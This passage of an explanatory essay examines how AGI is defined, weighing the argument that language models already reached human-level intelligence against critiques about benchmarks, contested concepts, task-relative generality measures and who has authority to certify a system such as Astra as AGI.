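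Astra's results on other tests are a poor guide to its profile score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding passages in texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens, up from 73.8% for Sol. But finding a passage in a long text doesn't require remembering it a month later, and GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes when its working record fills up and search the earlier parts of the record. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count this as a workaround rather than memory. How much credit it deserves depends on whether Astra improves with experience, which the passage-finding test doesn't measure.

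### The argument that AGI came before Astra

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* seven months before Astra's launch, argues that it does. According to Daily Nous, the four academics, two of them philosophers, consider the conclusion straightforward once certain confusions are cleared away and machines are compared fairly with humans. If they are right, AGI existed before Astra, which is at most a better AGI than its predecessors.

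Their argument begins with what general intelligence does not require. In her summary for the University of California, Erika Johnson explains that an AGI need not exceed human mental capacity, and that many qualities people associate with human thinking are inessential. The first point is hard to dispute, since people are generally intelligent and none is superintelligent. Which human qualities are inessential is more controversial. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, which they have since revised to answer Chen and colleagues, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) define "true intelligence" by how a system is organised. Among other things, the system must combine information from a body's senses and revise its knowledge as it learns. They acknowledge that their definition is a stipulation and that the word "true" implies approval.

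Chen and colleagues next argue that machines' intelligence should be judged by performance, just as people judge each other's intelligence from what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. They concede that nobody can explain in detail how language models acquired their abilities. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that a field that can't explain its successes has no principled basis for planning its next decade of research. That is a reasonable worry about research planning, but it doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, because a definition can identify which systems qualify without specifying how to build them.

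The evidence comes in three tiers of increasing difficulty:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues argue that leading language models had met the Turing-test and expert levels by February 2026. They conclude that these models were generally intelligent, because few people make revolutionary discoveries and AGI doesn't have to be superhuman.

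Subasioglu and Subasioglu doubt that the tiers together provide evidence of a single property. A collection of tests can establish general intelligence only if each test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and they think nobody has shown this for most benchmarks. The objection is stronger for machines than for people. A person who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly also fill in a form. Medal-level mathematics from a language model is weaker evidence that it can fill in a form, so a tester would have to check both abilities directly.

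They also object that a benchmark score reflects both the ability to learn and prior exposure to the material. An intelligent adult who has never studied chemistry may fail a chemistry exam, while a model may pass because the questions were in its training text. They cite ARC-AGI-2, on which systems that had mastered the previous version scored in the low single digits. That example is now out of date, because Astra scores 95.0% in OpenAI's table and Opus 5 scores 90.4%. The general objection still holds, since developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles.

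The claim about practical reasoning is the most open to question. Around the time of the *Nature* article, GPT-5.2 passed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Chen and colleagues could reply that most adults can't animate a video or model a building either. This is a good reply to their question of whether a system is intelligent in the way that an ordinary person is. It also shows why their conclusion, even if correct, wouldn't meet the Charter's definition, since nearly every adult is generally intelligent but no adult outperforms other people at most economically valuable work.

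### Description mixed with value

Some disagreements about AGI might continue even if both sides had every test result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms from politics, art and morality that competent speakers keep disputing because the terms both describe and appraise. Subasioglu and Subasioglu use the related idea of a thick evaluative concept, such as "cruel", which both describes and condemns how someone behaves.

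Calling a machine generally intelligent likewise describes its abilities and suggests that those are the abilities that matter. Two people might agree that a system writes excellent software but comforts the bereaved badly. One might call it AGI because software is important to the economy, while the other refuses because care is central to human intelligence. Another software test wouldn't settle this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds the same pattern in a 2023 dispute over whether an early language model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but not about whether it counted.

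The paper predicts that evidence about capabilities won't be enough to end the disagreement, without claiming that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. The prediction seems right, but it's easy to exaggerate how much of the dispute over Astra is about values. Whether Astra can learn from a month of work and whether it can do an accountant's job as well as an accountant are factual questions, and nobody has published an answer to either. People with very different values could agree on the answers, which would leave them less to dispute.

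### Generality depends on a choice of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It begins with a dilemma in defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem. If "any problem" is unrestricted, it includes problems that no computer program can solve, such as determining for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. If the definition includes only problems that a system could solve, the choice of restriction largely determines what counts as AGI. "All human tasks" is one such restriction.

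The paper therefore makes AGI relative to four choices: a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that determines how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of computation, memory, practice, time and tools. The performance of an agent A on a task τ is Π(τ, A; B), which can run from 0 to 1. One measure of A's generality is its average performance over tasks drawn from μ:

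G(A) = average of Π(τ, A; B), with τ drawn from μ

A stricter measure is the highest score that A reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%. If an agent scores 0.9 on every desk task and 0.1 on every physical one, the results depend on the share of tasks that are desk tasks.

| Share of tasks done at a desk | Average score | Score reached on at least 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.1 |
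| 89% | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.9 |

The agent is the same in every row. Replacing one desk task in a hundred with a physical one hardly changes the agent's average but cuts the stricter score from 0.9 to 0.1. *The Relativity of AGI* calls groups of tasks that can cause such a fall "cliff sets", and proves that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. The risk is greatest for a system that only just passes. An average is more stable, because replacing 1% of the tasks can't change it by more than 0.01, but it hides complete failure at rare tasks.

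On this account, "AGI has arrived" is neither true nor false until the speaker says which tasks count, how often they come up and what resources the system may use. Huang's post specified none of these. Some choices are still better than others. Examiners issue driving licences even though whether someone is "a safe driver" also depends on which roads and weather are considered. Similarly, a distribution of tasks that reflects the jobs people do would be more useful to a labour ministry than one made up of grid games.

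The paper also argues that no computer program could correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out such a program for any non-trivial property of what programs do. An AI system that kept rewriting itself could therefore not rely on a general procedure to certify that each new version was still AGI. The theorem does not rule out testing one system on a random sample of stated tasks, which gives enough certainty for most practical decisions.

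### Dropping the term, certifying it or narrowing it

One response is to stop using the term AGI. Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues would replace it with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", Amodei prefers "powerful AI", and Mann prefers "transformative AI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal. TechRadar argues on practical grounds for caring less about the label, because an AI doctor has to diagnose illness but needn't understand the deep complexities of the universe. A hospital would learn more from a system's diagnostic error rate than from whether it counts as AGI.

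The proposed replacements for "AGI" involve similar choices, however. "Superhuman adaptable intelligence" still requires someone to decide which tasks have utility, and "powerful AI" requires someone to decide which fields are relevant. Critics also can't drop the term on OpenAI's behalf, because its Charter promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI, and that promise is empty unless someone can say what AGI is.

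*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes keeping the term but examining the authority behind each definition. An auditor would ask who wrote the definition, who gains if a system meets it, who may certify that it does, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise the standard. The paper uses "definitional sovereignty" to mean a public institution's ability to contest, certify and revise definitions it has taken from companies. Huang's declaration would do badly in such an audit because he is the chief executive of a supplier and issued the verdict himself, without a published standard.

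An audit like this exposes conflicts of interest, but it can't fill in what a definition leaves out. Even the independent panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 had no published criterion to apply. The paper's only author did all the scoring, and he acknowledges that others still need to test the method.

The paper draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a particular purpose. Legislators do this when they set the age of majority at 18. People mature gradually, but courts and shops need a rule they can apply. A country can set different ages for voting and driving without contradicting itself, and AGI could similarly have several precise meanings.

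A forecaster mainly needs a question that someone can settle by a certain date. Metaculus' model-car test is somewhat arbitrary, but two forecasters who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still bet on it. The parties to a contract need a standard that neither can easily manipulate and that a court could apply, which is why dates suited OpenAI and Microsoft better than AGI. A tax on labour-replacing machines would have to be based on a measure of the work they do rather than on their scores on grid games.

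A safety law needs a standard that takes effect before a system causes harm, and general intelligence may be the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI's safety rules include a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which Axios describes as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached this level and limited access to its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, without having to decide whether Astra was AGI. But OpenAI wrote that standard and applied it to its own model, so a legislature that adopted a similar standard would still have to decide who does the testing.
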